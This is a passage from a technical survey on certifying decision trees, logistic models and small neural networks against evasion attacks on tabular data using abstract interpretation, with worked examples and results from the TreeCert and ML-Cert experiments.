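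Extra variables can also make the analysis less precise. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (Kincaid and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a loop raises a variable from 1 to 5 in steps of 1. A polyhedral analysis finds both the lower and upper limits of the variable. If the loop also adds the variable's value to a second variable, which has no influence on the first, the analysis finds only the upper limit.

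The attacker's counters are extra variables of this sort, since they record what happens without affecting it. An analysis that tracks only the remaining budget K computes the range [5, 10] after one round and [0, 10] after two. A third round doesn't change the range, because a rule applies only if K is at least its cost, so widening after round 2 preserves K ≥ 0. If the analyser also tracks the counters a and b, K ≥ 0 follows from a + b ≤ 2. The analyser therefore does not store K ≥ 0 separately, and loses it when widening deletes a + b ≤ 2.

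Monniaux mentions a remedy of running several analyses one after another, each on a larger set of variables. Here the analysis of K alone gives K ≥ 0, and the analysis with counters gives K = 10 − 5a − 4b, which widening preserves. Together they imply 5a + 4b ≤ 10, which is enough to certify (8, 7).

One can also avoid the rounds altogether by fixing the form of the invariant and solving for its constants, a technique that Monniaux discusses under the name of exact solving. For the attacker, the natural form is 5a + 4b ≤ c, with c unknown. Rule r1 applies only if the attacker has spent at most K − 5, where K now stands for the initial budget, and it adds 5 to the amount spent. Rule r2 applies only up to K − 4 and adds 4. The constraint holds after every round if

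c ≥ min(c, K − 5) + 5 and c ≥ min(c, K − 4) + 4.

If c were smaller than K − 5, the first inequality would require c ≥ c + 5, which is impossible. So c is at least K − 5, and the first inequality then requires c ≥ K. Since c = K satisfies both inequalities, it is the smallest solution. This calculation is equally short for a budget of 10 and a budget of 10,000, but someone has to choose the form of the constraint in advance. That choice is easy for rewriting rules, because the coefficients come from the rules' costs.

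### Non-linear arithmetic

Rewriting rules and tree splits contain only linear steps, but a handwritten perturbation program may contain nonlinear ones. For example, a form might ask for the side x1 of a square plot of land and calculate the area as x2 = x1 · x1. If an applicant whose plot has a side of 6 can misstate it by up to 1, the reachable instances lie on the curve x2′ = (x1′)² between x1′ = 5 and x1′ = 7.

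A polyhedron cannot describe a curve. A common approximation replaces one of the two factors with its range, here [5, 7], which gives

5x1′ ≤ x2′ ≤ 7x1′.

Suppose a leaf with the wrong label covers the region 5.9 < x1 ≤ 6.1 and x2 > 40. At x1′ = 6.1, the approximation allows an area of up to 42.7, so the leaf looks reachable. The true area there is 37.21, so the leaf is unreachable and the alarm is false.

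The analyser can divide the range of x1′ into four pieces of width 0.5 and analyse each separately. Only two of them overlap with the leaf's range for x1. At the relevant values, the approximation limits the area to at most 6.5 · 6.1 = 39.65 in the piece from 6 to 6.5, and to at most 36 in the piece from 5.5 to 6. Neither exceeds 40, so the analyser can certify the instance.

Sometimes a little algebra removes the non-linear step. A logistic regression model predicts +1 if

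1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + k)) ≥ 0.5,

where w is a vector of weights and k a constant. Calzavara and colleagues note that a direct analysis of this function would be very imprecise. The condition holds exactly when w·x + k ≥ 0, however, and ML-Cert translates the model into this linear test. No such shortcut exists for a neural network that uses the hyperbolic tangent inside its neurons. Calzavara and colleagues therefore restrict ML-Cert to networks with the function max(0, z), which is linear on each side of zero.

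### Equivalent programs with different verdicts

The two versions of the logistic model make the same predictions, but an analyser can prove much more about one than about the other. The loop and its unrolled version also have the same outputs, but only the unrolled version leads to a certificate for (8, 8). Carpenter and Giacobazzi call abstract interpretation "inherently intensional", meaning that its precision depends on the form of the code as well as on what the code computes. They also prove that, for any non-trivial domain, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is locally complete for given inputs.

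Kincaid and Zhu note that Rice's theorem rules out any useful analysis that gives equivalent results for all equivalent programs. They look for analyses that behave predictably under particular changes to a program. For one class, which they call robust algebraic analyses, they prove that unrolling a loop or splitting it into phases never makes the result less precise. For other analyses, splitting a loop can make the result worse. They give polyhedral analysis with widening as an example of an analysis that is not robust.

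For attackers with a budget, though, complete unrolling is safe even with ordinary polyhedra. To prove this, let P be the polyhedron that the loop analysis returns.

1. P contains the starting state, and one more round of the loop does not leave P.
2. Assignments, random choices, tests and joins all preserve inclusion, so a smaller polyhedron before the step gives a smaller one after it, or the same one.
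3. The state after the first copy of the loop's body therefore lies inside P, and so does the state after every later copy.

The unrolled version therefore certifies every instance that the loop version certifies. The argument depends on removing the loop completely, because if part of it remained, the analyser might need widening, which does not preserve inclusion.

### Following each path separately

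All the false alarms for the rewriting-rule attackers come from joins or from widening, and a loop-free program needs no widening. If the analyser also avoids joins, it can follow each path through the program with its own polyhedron. For programs with linear steps, this analysis is exact over the real numbers:

1. The starting polyhedron contains only the instance itself.
2. Linear assignments, additions of a value from a fixed interval and linear tests are all exact, so after each step the polyhedron contains the states that some run along this path can reach and no others.
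3. The tree's splits are further linear tests. If a polyhedron is not empty when it arrives at a leaf, any point in it is the result of a real attack.
4. Every run follows one of finitely many paths, so the analyser misses no attack.

The analysis therefore reaches a leaf exactly when the attacker can, and it certifies an instance exactly when that instance is robust. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which concerns programs in general, including those with unbounded loops. The library must again support strict inequalities. The analysis needs no separate paths for failed tests, because a rule whose test fails changes nothing, and the option to do nothing already covers that case.

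The running attacker has seven paths: it can use no rule, use r1 or r2 once, or use two rules in the sequence r1r1, r1r2, r2r1 or r2r2. On (8, 8), the path that uses r2 twice gives x2′ between 8 and 10 and never 10.5, because the count along this path is exactly 2. On (6, 8) with the second tree, the path that uses r1 twice gives x1′ between 4 and 6 and x2′ = 8. On (20, 4), every path that uses a rule ends at its first test. All three instances are therefore certified.

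The difficulty is the number of paths. With the census rules and a budget of 60, the attacker can apply at most 12 rules in a row. Four rules and 12 steps give 4^12 full-length sequences, or about 16.8 million. Most exceed the budget, since two of the rules use 10 units of the budget each. The table counts the sequences of any length that fit within the largest budgets in ML-Cert's experiments, ignoring preconditions.

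| Attacker | Budget | Longest sequence | Affordable sequences | Combinations of rule counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| House | 40 | 8 | 87,381 | 495 |
| Census | 60 | 12 | 215,125 | 588 |
| Wine | 60 | 30 | about 1.7 billion | 3,766 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because they ignore the order of the rules. In all four attackers, each rule changes a different feature, so no rule can affect another's precondition, and the total cost does not depend on the order. All sequences that apply each rule the same number of times lead to the same set of altered instances, which is a box. The analyser can therefore follow one sequence for each combination of counts and still cover exactly the same instances.

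For the census data, this means at most 588 boxes per instance, or about 1.7 million for a test set of roughly 2,900 instances, so an exact analysis of the published attackers looks feasible. The reduction is smaller when several rules act on the same feature, because one rule can move the feature into or out of the range where another applies, and the analyser again has to account for the order of the rules.

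Even when there are many paths, the exact analysis need not cover the whole test set. Monniaux describes a two-stage approach of this kind for processor caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. Fast approximate analyses first determine whether the data is in the cache for most memory accesses, and a slower exact analysis handles the rest. On many examples, this sped up the overall calculation of a program's running time because fewer undecided cases were left for the later stages.

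For decision trees, the polyhedral analysis could first certify most robust instances, and a quick search for attacks could identify many of the unsafe ones. Only the remaining instances would need the exact analysis. The exact analysis gives the same verdict however the program is written, so two independent implementations must agree on every instance. Monniaux and his colleagues found a subtle bug in their cache analysis by comparing its results with those of a slower exact method.

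## Measured precision and running time

False alarms are easy to construct by hand, but only experiments can show how often they occur with real data. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese ran such experiments for TreeCert in 2020 and again for ML-Cert. Both times they compared the certified bound with the true loss under attack, which they computed by exhaustive search, and timed each calculation.

### Data, trees and attackers

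Both studies use three public data sets. The numbers in the table come from the ML-Cert article. The test sets contain 10% of the Census and House data and 20% of the smaller Wine data.

| Data set | What the tree predicts | Instances | Features | Test instances (approx.) | Larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 29,169 | 51 | 2,900 | 75% |
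| House | whether a house costs at least the median price | 21,613 | 19 | 2,160 | 51% |
| Wine | whether a wine scores at least 6 out of 10 | 6,497 | 12 | 1,300 | 63% |

Calzavara and colleagues trained the trees with scikit-learn. For ML-Cert, they tried every power of two from 2 to 1,024 as the number of leaves and kept the one that did best in cross-validation on the training data. Each experiment uses a single tree, and neither tool supports groups of trees.

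The attacker has four rewriting rules per data set. These are the rules for Census, with the largest change that a budget of 60 allows if the attacker spends it all on one rule and the precondition continues to hold:

| Feature | Precondition | Change per use | Cost | Largest change with 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0 to 100,000 | up by 200 | 5 | 2,400 |
| Capital loss | 0 to 100,000 | down by 200 | 5 | 2,400 |
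| Weekly working hours | 0 to 40 | up by 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Age | 0 to 40 | up by 1 | 10 | 6 |

For House, every rule costs 5. The attacker can add 50 square feet to the living space, the land, or the average living space of the 15 closest houses, or move the construction year forward by 10. For Wine, the attacker can slightly change the residual sugar, alcohol, volatile acidity and free sulfur dioxide.

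As with the rules in *TREANT*, Calzavara and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, and some of the rules are more believable than others. A seller could misstate the size of a house more easily than the average size of its 15 neighbours. The results are therefore a test of the analysis and only a loose estimate of what real attackers could do.

The budgets in the ML-Cert experiments run from 10 to 60 in steps of 10. For House they stop at 40, because the exhaustive search was too slow at larger budgets.

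### Representative attacks

The exhaustive search uses a method from the paper on boosted trees, in which Calzavara and colleagues divide the range of each feature into the intervals

(−∞, v1], (v1, v2], ..., (vk−1, vk], (vk, +∞),

where v1, ..., vk are the values that occur in the training data. Together, the intervals of all features divide the space into cells, and all instances in a cell follow the same path through any tree whose thresholds come from those values. One instance per cell is enough to represent all the others. When the tree is already trained, its own thresholds suffice, which usually leaves far fewer cells.

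The running example has one threshold per feature, x1 = 5 and x2 = 10, which gives four cells. With a budget of 10, the attacker can move (6, 8) into only one other cell, represented by (5, 8), so the search needs two predictions, one for each instance. With a budget of 20, the attacker can also reach (6, 11), using 12 units of the budget, and (5, 11), using 17, so the search covers all four cells and needs four predictions.

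An attacker who can move each of r features across m thresholds can reach up to (m + 1)^r cells, a number that grows exponentially with r. With a larger budget, the attacker can cross more thresholds and apply longer sequences of rules, although many of these sequences lead to the same cell.

Calzavara and colleagues describe the running time as growing exponentially with the budget too, since each additional 10 units multiplied it by two to three on Census. These measurements do not rule out slower growth. With four attackable features, the number of distinct cells can grow at most with the fourth power of m + 1. If m + 1 is proportional to the budget, fourth-power growth would multiply the running time by 2.4 between budgets of 40 and 50 and by 2.1 between 50 and 60, which also fits the measurements. The difference would matter when extrapolating to much larger budgets.

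### Certified and true loss under attack

TreeCert's bounds were close to the true values but not always exact. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* reports a certified loss of 0.40 for Wine at a budget of 60, compared with a true loss of 0.38. For House at a budget of 40, the certified loss is 0.19 and the true loss is 0.18.

Two rates measure such gaps. The false positive rate is the share of robust instances that the tool fails to certify. The false discovery rate is the share of uncertified instances that are robust. Calculated from the rounded losses, the false positive rate is about 3% for Wine and 1% for House, and the false discovery rate is about 5% for both.

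ML-Cert's bounds for decision trees match the true loss to two decimal places in all 16 combinations of data set and budget. The table shows results for the smallest and largest budgets.

| Data set | Budget | Error without attack | True loss under attack | ML-Cert's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Census | 60 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| House | 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
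| House | 40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Wine | 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Wine | 60 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Calzavara and colleagues count 9 false alarms across all these experiments. The test sets contain roughly 27,000 robust cases, counting each instance once per budget, so about one in 3,000 went uncertified. The count of false alarms may be slightly too low. In their table, 10 of the 16 false positive rates are starred as approximately zero, and if each reflects at least one false alarm, the total is at least 10.

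The stars also suggest that some false alarms were close to being real attacks. Census has a star at a budget of 40 but an exact zero at 50. A larger budget should not make an uncertified instance certifiable, so the false alarms at 40 had probably become real attacks at 50.

The two tools' results for House are not directly comparable, because the true loss at a budget of 40 is 0.18 in the TreeCert paper and 0.16 in the ML-Cert article. The true loss is an exact value, so it can differ only if the tree, the test instances or the attacker changed. The improvement in the bound may therefore not come from the analysis alone.

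On Wine, a classifier that always predicts the larger class would be wrong on 37% of the wines, and no attacker could change its predictions. The tree is much more accurate than this classifier without an attack, but the bound shows that it is slightly less accurate against an attacker with a budget of 60.

A certified bound can also help in choosing between models. The logistic regression model for Wine has an ordinary error of 0.27, worse than the tree's 0.23. But at a budget of 60, its certified loss is 0.33, below the tree's true loss of 0.38, so the logistic model is certain to do better against this attacker on this test set.

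ML-Cert was about as precise for the logistic models, with one reported false alarm in total, and somewhat less precise for neural networks. On Census, it failed to certify up to 2% of the robust instances for the neural network, and its bound exceeded the estimated loss by at most 0.01. The baseline is weaker for these models because the representative attacks come from the thresholds of the decision trees and may miss attacks on other kinds of models. Some of the apparent false alarms could therefore be real attacks.

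The baseline is exact for decision trees, but it can only be used to check precision up to a budget of 40, so the House results don't show how many false alarms would occur at a budget of 100. At that budget, the exact method that checks one box per combination of rule counts would need 10,626 boxes per instance, or about 23 million for the test set. A computer could plausibly check that many against a single tree. The limit of 40 therefore comes from the baseline's search, not from the difficulty of the problem.

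### The effect of trace partitioning

Much of ML-Cert's precision comes from trace partitioning, which preserves information about which rules can apply to an instance. Calzavara and colleagues measured its effect by analysing a tree with 256 leaves for each data set, with and without partitioning. The table shows the average time per instance and the number of uncertified instances, including those the tree gets wrong without any attack.

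| Data set | Budget | Uncertified, with | Uncertified, without | Seconds, with | Seconds, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 10 | 462 | 462 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Census | 60 | 636 | 636 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| House | 10 | 246 | 263 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| House | 40 | 364 | 419 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Wine | 10 | 361 | 370 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Wine | 60 | 500 | 523 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Both versions of the analysis are sound, so every instance that only the partitioned version certifies is a false alarm in the unpartitioned version. For House at a budget of 40, there are 55 such instances, which means at least 13% of the alarms without partitioning were false. This is much higher than the near-zero false-alarm rates in the main experiments.

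The Wine results also help to explain TreeCert's imprecision, since TreeCert has no trace partitioning. With a test set of about 1,300 wines, 523 uncertified instances correspond to a loss of 0.40, which matches TreeCert's bound in the 2020 paper, and 500 correspond to 0.38, which matches the true loss reported there. Forgotten preconditions therefore probably account for nearly all of the gap between TreeCert's bound and the true loss.

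On Census, partitioning made the analysis of the tree 2.5 times slower at a budget of 60 and certified no additional instances. The preconditions are still relevant in these data, because partitioning removed 168 false alarms for the logistic model with the same attacker. For this tree, the extra instances in the merged description apparently never reached a leaf that would have changed a verdict.

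On House, partitioning made the analysis faster as well as more precise. Calzavara and colleagues note that the inventors of trace partitioning had seen the same effect, and explain that an analysis without partitioning may need many more rounds to reach a stable result. The largest improvement was for the House neural network at a budget of 40, where the time per instance fell from 9.50 to 0.85 seconds and the number of uncertified instances from 736 to 257.

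### Running time

*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* compares running times on Census of less than one hour for TreeCert and more than 12 hours for the exhaustive search, but at different budgets. TreeCert's time covers the budgets from 20 to 80 shown in the paper's plot, while the search's time is for a budget of 100, which the plot omits.

The ML-Cert article reports that for Census at a budget of 60, ML-Cert took 46 minutes, while the search for representative attacks took 2.4 hours. For House at a budget of 40, ML-Cert took around 6 minutes and the search almost 4 hours. The House tree has many different thresholds, which increases the number of cells the search has to cover but affects ML-Cert much less.

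The search can be faster than ML-Cert at small budgets. The table compares their running times on Census. ML-Cert's times are the reported averages per instance multiplied by the size of the test set. The ranges for the search are estimates, obtained by starting from 2.4 hours at a budget of 60 and dividing by two or three for each step down in budget, in line with the reported growth.

| Budget | ML-Cert, minutes | Exhaustive search, minutes (estimated below 60) |
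|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 1 to 5 |
| 20 | 54 | 2 to 9 |
| 30 | 67 | 5 to 18 |
| 40 | 60 | 16 to 36 |
| 50 | 65 | 48 to 72 |
| 60 | 46 | 144 |

On these estimates, the search is faster up to a budget of 40, and the two methods are about equal at 50. Since the search is also exact, there is little reason to prefer abstract interpretation for weak attackers on Census. The advantage of abstract interpretation is that its running time barely depends on the budget, and ML-Cert was faster at a budget of 60 than at 30.

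Tree size also has a limited effect on running time. When Calzavara and colleagues quadrupled the number of leaves for Census from 256 to 1,024, the average time per instance rose by a factor of only about 1.5, from 0.21 to 0.31 seconds at the smallest budget and from 0.64 to 1.01 seconds at the largest. One likely reason is that the analyser skips every part of the tree that the attacker's polyhedron cannot reach.

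The absolute times are less reliable than these ratios. The main experiment considered only trees with at most 1,024 leaves, yet its Census tree took 0.66 seconds per instance at a budget of 10, more than twice as long as the tree with 1,024 leaves in the experiment on tree size.

### Later experiments

No independent replication of either study seems to have appeared by late 2026. Two of the three original researchers have since moved on to groups of trees and attackers defined by a distance. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) cites the TreeCert paper as related work but compares its new verifier with other tools.

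Leong, Avdalovic and Barbosa (2025), in *Program Verification for Rigorous Analysis of Decision Tree Ensembles against Specifications*, also treat verifying trees as a program verification problem. They use theorem proving, in which a tool derives the required property by logical deduction, and test the approach in two case studies on tree ensembles.

The idea behind representative attacks remains useful for checking weaker searches. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested tree-based detectors of network intrusions with an attack that tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed interval. Such an attack can miss a vulnerable region between two thresholds, so the study added a search that takes the thresholds into account. At the large perturbation size of 0.5, a random forest and a boosted group of trees detected 99.3% and 99.2% of the altered malicious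 traffic. The study then solved the attacker's problem exactly, using mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers), to check whether changing several features at once could do more damage. The exact solution confirmed that the detectors were robust, but only for changes within a box, without rewriting rules or a shared budget.

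## How the perturbation model decides what can be certified

The instances an attacker can reach may form a box, a union of boxes, a curved surface or a few separate points. For each main perturbation model, the table lists the description that fits this set exactly and the extra instances that other descriptions add.

| Perturbation model | Shape of A(x) | Exact description | What other descriptions add |
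|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum change per feature | box | intervals | nothing |
| Separate limits for raising and lowering each feature | lopsided box | intervals | nothing |
| Common budget, cost proportional to the change | polyhedron | polyhedra | intervals add changes that exceed the budget |
| Common budget, fixed cost per use of a rule | union of boxes | one box per combination of rule counts | a single polyhedron adds the points between the boxes |
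| Linear ties between features | slice of a box | polyhedra | intervals add records that break the tie |
| Non-linear ties | curved surface | none of the usual domains | polyhedra add points around the surface |
| Changes of category | separate points | one state per category | intervals and polyhedra add mixtures of categories |

### Maximum change per feature

The simplest attacker can shift each feature once, by up to a fixed amount in either direction. This is the L∞ attacker of most research on evasion, and as a program it needs no loop, branches or counters:

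```
attack_max_change(x1, x2):
    x1 = x1 + any value in [-1, 1]
    x2 = x2 + any value in [-1, 1]
    return (x1, x2)
```

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 1 can move the input (8, 7) to any point in the box [7, 9] × [6, 8], and nowhere else. Each tree split tests one feature, so it cuts a box into two smaller boxes, and the interval domain represents the reachable inputs exactly at every leaf. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (Ranzato, Urban and Zanella, 2021) uses this property to get complete results from Silva, an interval-based verifier that accepts single trees and ensembles.

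Calzavara and colleagues tested this kind of attacker with ML-Cert. They kept the four attackable features of each data set and let the attacker change each one in either direction by up to the size of one rule application. For example, where a rule adds 50 square feet to a house, the new attacker can add or subtract up to 50. They analysed a tree with 256 leaves for each data set, once with Apron's interval domain, Box, and once with its polyhedra library, Polka. The table gives the number of instances without a certificate and the average time per instance.

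| Data set | Uncertified, Box | Uncertified, Polka | Seconds, Box | Seconds, Polka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 492 | 492 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| House | 267 | 266 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Wine | 372 | 372 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Box was roughly 6 to 14 times as fast. The times are rounded to hundredths of a second, so these ratios are approximate.

The two domains should agree on every instance in exact arithmetic, and Calzavara and colleagues do not explain the extra instance for House. Strict inequalities may be the cause, because a domain that stores only closed intervals treats a value exactly on a threshold as if it could also lie above it. Floor areas and construction years are whole numbers, so either one plus the maximum change can easily equal a threshold.

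Since both domains are sound, a user can run Box on every instance and then Polka only on those that Box fails to certify. Calzavara and colleagues propose this for the House neural network, where Box left 392 instances uncertified and Polka left 277. They estimate that the two steps would take about 12 minutes instead of an hour. For the House tree, judging by the average times, they would take about 2 minutes instead of 8. But Box alone is nearly always enough for a single tree and this attacker, and on the House tree Polka could certify only one more instance.

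In two dimensions, the inputs within a given L1 distance of an instance form a diamond, and those within a given Euclidean distance form a circle, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) illustrate for neural networks in *SoK*. A diamond has straight sides, so a polyhedron can describe it exactly, but the smallest box around it also includes extra points at the box's corners. No polyhedron can describe a circle exactly. These limits hardly matter for a single tree, because one can calculate the distance from the instance to each leaf's box directly.

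### Limits that depend on cost

A symmetric limit treats raising and lowering a feature as equally easy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, set a separate limit for each direction. They rank the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high, and allow smaller changes where the cost is higher. For instance, registering a new domain name costs spammers less than renting a new server, so the attacker can raise a count of domain names further than a count of IP addresses.

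The limits on the attacker's changes can also depend on the instance. In one example, the attacker cannot change benign instances at all. If an instance is malicious and the model's score for it is above 0.9, the attacker can only raise the feature's value. For all other malicious instances, the attacker can change the value by 10% in either direction.

If an attacker can change features by up to 10% of their values, the possible perturbed inputs for any given instance still form a box. TreeCert's first stage would need polyhedra for this rule, because it analyses the attacker before the instance is known and the limit depends on the starting value x. Chen and colleagues scale all features to lie between 0 and 1, so the rule becomes 0.9x ≤ x′ ≤ 1.1x, where x′ is the perturbed value, and a polyhedron describes it exactly.

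Chen and colleagues use the limits for training. At every candidate split, the limits determine which training instances an attacker could push across the threshold, and the algorithm chooses a split that still performs well in the worst case. In a case study on Twitter spam, evading their best model was 10.6 times as costly as evading a model trained the ordinary way. Wider limits generally lowered accuracy and did not always make the model more robust.

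Chen and colleagues also state that their threat model is as expressive as rewriting rules. This is wrong for attackers who have one budget for all features, because separate limits on each feature always produce a box. With rules r1 and r2 and a budget of 10, the attacker in the running example can turn (6, 8) into any point of a unit square and two line segments. The smallest box around this set is [4, 6] × [8, 10], which includes (4, 10), a point that would require a budget of 18. Chen and colleagues leave total budgets to future work.

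### A common budget

Even an oversized box can yield valid certificates. Calzavara and colleagues note that Silva's soundness depends on a description that covers all of A(x), and they consider this coverage infeasible to check in general. For rewriting rules with positive costs, however, a suitable box is easy to calculate. The attacker in the running example can use each rule at most twice, so x1 falls by at most 2 and x2 rises by at most 2. Any interval-based verifier can then check this box.

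For the running tree, this check would cause no false alarms. An instance with the label −1 gets the label +1 as soon as x1 falls to 5 or x2 rises above 10. The attacker never needs to change both features, so the budget that links them doesn't affect the result.

The link matters when a leaf with the wrong label requires several changes at once. Suppose such a leaf covers x1 ≤ 4.5 and x2 > 9.5, and the instance is again (6, 8). The box contains (4, 10), so the leaf looks reachable. The polyhedron from the loop analysis satisfies

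5(x1 − x1′) + 4(x2′ − x2) ≤ 10.

Moving both features by 1.5 would bring the left side to 13.5, so the polyhedron misses the leaf and the analyser certifies the instance.

With fixed costs per use, even the polyhedron contains instances that the attacker cannot reach. These extra instances would disappear if the cost were proportional to the size of the change. Suppose lowering x1 costs 5 per unit and raising x2 costs 4 per unit. The attacker can then reach exactly the triangle with corners (6, 8), (4, 8) and (6, 10.5) from (6, 8), which is what the loop analysis computes for the original attacker. The instance (8, 8), a false alarm under fixed costs, would be unsafe, because a budget of 10 could raise x2 to 10.5.

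Rewriting rules cannot express some changes exactly. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) estimates the cost of attacks in dollars and includes "credit piggybacking", in which a person pays someone with a good credit record to share it. Each purchase turns a score x into (x + 1)/2, which halves the gap between the score and 1. A score of 0.4 rises to 0.7 after one purchase and 0.85 after two. A rewriting rule adds a value from the same interval at every score in its range, so it can only approximate an increase that depends on the score. A perturbation program can express the purchase as one linear assignment, which polyhedra handle exactly.

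### Linear ties between features

Many records contain features that depend on one another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies of attacks on tabular data, gives the example of a total debt that equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. A perturbation program can include this relationship in two ways, depending on how the deployed system works.

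If the system calculates a total from other features, the perturbation program has to recalculate it after the attack. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes credit scoring systems of this kind, where applicants control some features and the lender derives others out of their sight. If applicants submit the total themselves and the system rejects inconsistent records, the program should discard every run in which the total doesn't equal the sum of its parts.

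Forgetting the consistency check makes A(x) too large. Certificates remain valid, but some robust instances may not get one. Forgetting the recalculation is more serious. The program then keeps the old total and never produces the record that the model will receive, so the analyser may certify an instance whose prediction the attacker can flip.

Suppose an applicant has a mortgage of 10 and a card debt of 5, and can hide up to 2 of the card debt:

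```
card  = card + any value in [-2, 0]
total = mortgage + card
```

One leaf with the wrong label covers inputs with total ≤ 14 and card > 4.5. The total falls to 14 only if the card debt falls to 4, so the applicant cannot reach this leaf. The interval domain stores only the ranges [3, 5] for the card debt and [13, 15] for the total. These ranges allow a card debt of 4.8 with a total of 13.5, so the analyser raises a false alarm. A polyhedron also stores the equation total = 10 + card, which lets the analyser rule out the leaf and certify the applicant.

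In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues counted the ties in four data sets.

| Data set | Linear ties | Other ties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3 | 7 | the instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term |
| Botnet traffic | 326 | 34 | a packet has at most 1,500 bytes |
| Malware | 4 | 3 | the listed imports cannot outnumber all imports |
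| Phishing addresses | 7 | 7 | the host name is no longer than the whole address |

Most ties in the table are linear, but only because of the botnet data. In the other three data sets, 14 of 31 are linear. The seven nonlinear ties for phishing addresses are if-then-else conditions, which an analyser can handle by keeping a separate polyhedron for each case.

Dependencies between features also affect tests that search for attacks. Simonetto and colleagues tested a random forest that detects malware with an existing attack that ignores these dependencies. It fooled the model on 52% of the samples, but none of the altered samples was feasible. Their own search, which accounts for the dependencies, found feasible attacks for 39%. An attack that ignores dependencies can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because it can return records that the system would reject and miss feasible ones.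 A certifier that ignores a consistency check, by contrast, makes the model look less safe than it is.

### Ratios and other non-linear ties

In the loan data, the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

If the attacker changes only the loan amount L, the monthly instalment I is a linear function of L for any given applicant. At 1% a month over 36 months, for example, I is about 0.0332 · L. TreeCert's first stage could not use this relation, because the rate R and term T are still unknown at that point and the formula multiplies unknown quantities. To use it, the user would have to rerun the attacker analysis for every combination of rate and term in the test set. If the applicant can also switch from 36 to 60 months, the factor for 60 months is 0.0222, and the analyser needs one polyhedron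 for each term.

A ratio of two changed features is harder to analyze. Suppose an applicant with a debt of 10 and an income of 20 can understate the debt by up to 2 and overstate the income by up to 5. The lender then recalculates the debt-to-income ratio, which can range from 8/25 = 0.32 to 10/20 = 0.5. Suppose also that a leaf with the wrong label covers ratios up to 0.35 and incomes up to 22. An interval analysis, which tracks each range separately, cannot rule out that the applicant reaches this leaf. But the applicant cannot reach it, because at incomes up to 22 the ratio is at least 8/22, or about 0.364.

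Rewriting the tree solves this problem. A threshold is a constant and the income is positive, so debt/income ≤ 0.35 holds exactly when

debt ≤ 0.35 · income.

This test is linear, so polyhedra handle it exactly. In the example, the test would require a debt of at most 7.7, which the applicant cannot reach. ML-Cert uses similar algebra for logistic regression but translates each tree split unchanged, so users would have to rewrite ratio tests themselves. The rewriting fails for a product of two changed features, such as an area computed from length and width, because length · width ≤ 40 has no linear form.

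*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes provably satisfying complex constraints between features as "an ambitious endeavor". Its attack repairs constraints after they are broken, which works only for equations that define a single feature. A perturbation program that recalculates derived features satisfies the constraints automatically, but the analyser must then handle the non-linear formula.

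### Categories and individual fairness

Models often store a category as several features with the value 0 or 1, one for each possible category (one-hot encoding). Suppose a form allows the marital statuses "divorced", "never married" and "married". A divorced applicant can claim never to have married but cannot claim to be married, because that would require a certificate. The tree is

```
if divorced <= 0.5:
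    if never_married <= 0.5:  predict -1
    else:                     predict +1
else:                         predict +1
```

An applicant who can answer either "divorced" or "never married" is robust if both answers lead to +1. In this example they do, but the interval domain gives each answer's feature the range [0, 1], which allows both to be 0, so the analysis also reaches the label −1. Polyhedra can express that the two values add up to 1, but the polyhedron still contains the midpoint, where both features are 0.5. The midpoint passes both tests, so the analysis still reaches −1. To certify the applicant, the analyser has to keep the two answers as separate states. The number of states multiplies with each additional categorical feature.

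If the applicant could claim any status, the box would not cause a false alarm, because claiming to be married would really lead to −1. Nor would a box cause a false alarm for any other single tree trained on valid records, as long as the attacker can choose every category freely and the numerical features form a box, because each leaf contains at least one training record whose categories the attacker can copy. Boxes can cause false alarms when the attacker's choices are restricted or when the model is a group of trees.

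Ranzato and colleagues combine intervals with a domain in which exactly one of the features encoding each categorical attribute is 1 and the rest are 0. They illustrate the need for it with two trees that vote on "white" and "black" individuals. But the trees give the two groups different labels, so the alarm that the researchers call false is correct.

They aim to verify individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same prediction. This is mathematically the same as stability under perturbations, where A(x) is the set of people similar to x, and it doesn't depend on the correct label. They use four definitions of similarity, shown here for census data.

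| Relation | Who counts as similar | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | people whose numerical features differ slightly, such as an age difference of up to 3.95 years | box |
| Category | people who differ only in gender | separate points |
| Noise and category | people who differ in either or both of these ways | one box per category |
| Conditional | people up to age 37 who differ by at most 2.63 years, or people over 37 who differ by at most 5.26 | box, cut off at age 37 |

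The combined domain describes all four exactly, so the results are true fairness rates rather than lower bounds. Ranzato and colleagues also trained trees for fairness. For the noise-and-category relation, averaged over five data sets, these trees were fair to 90.6% of the people in the test sets, compared with 52.3% for ordinary trees. Their average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary trees.

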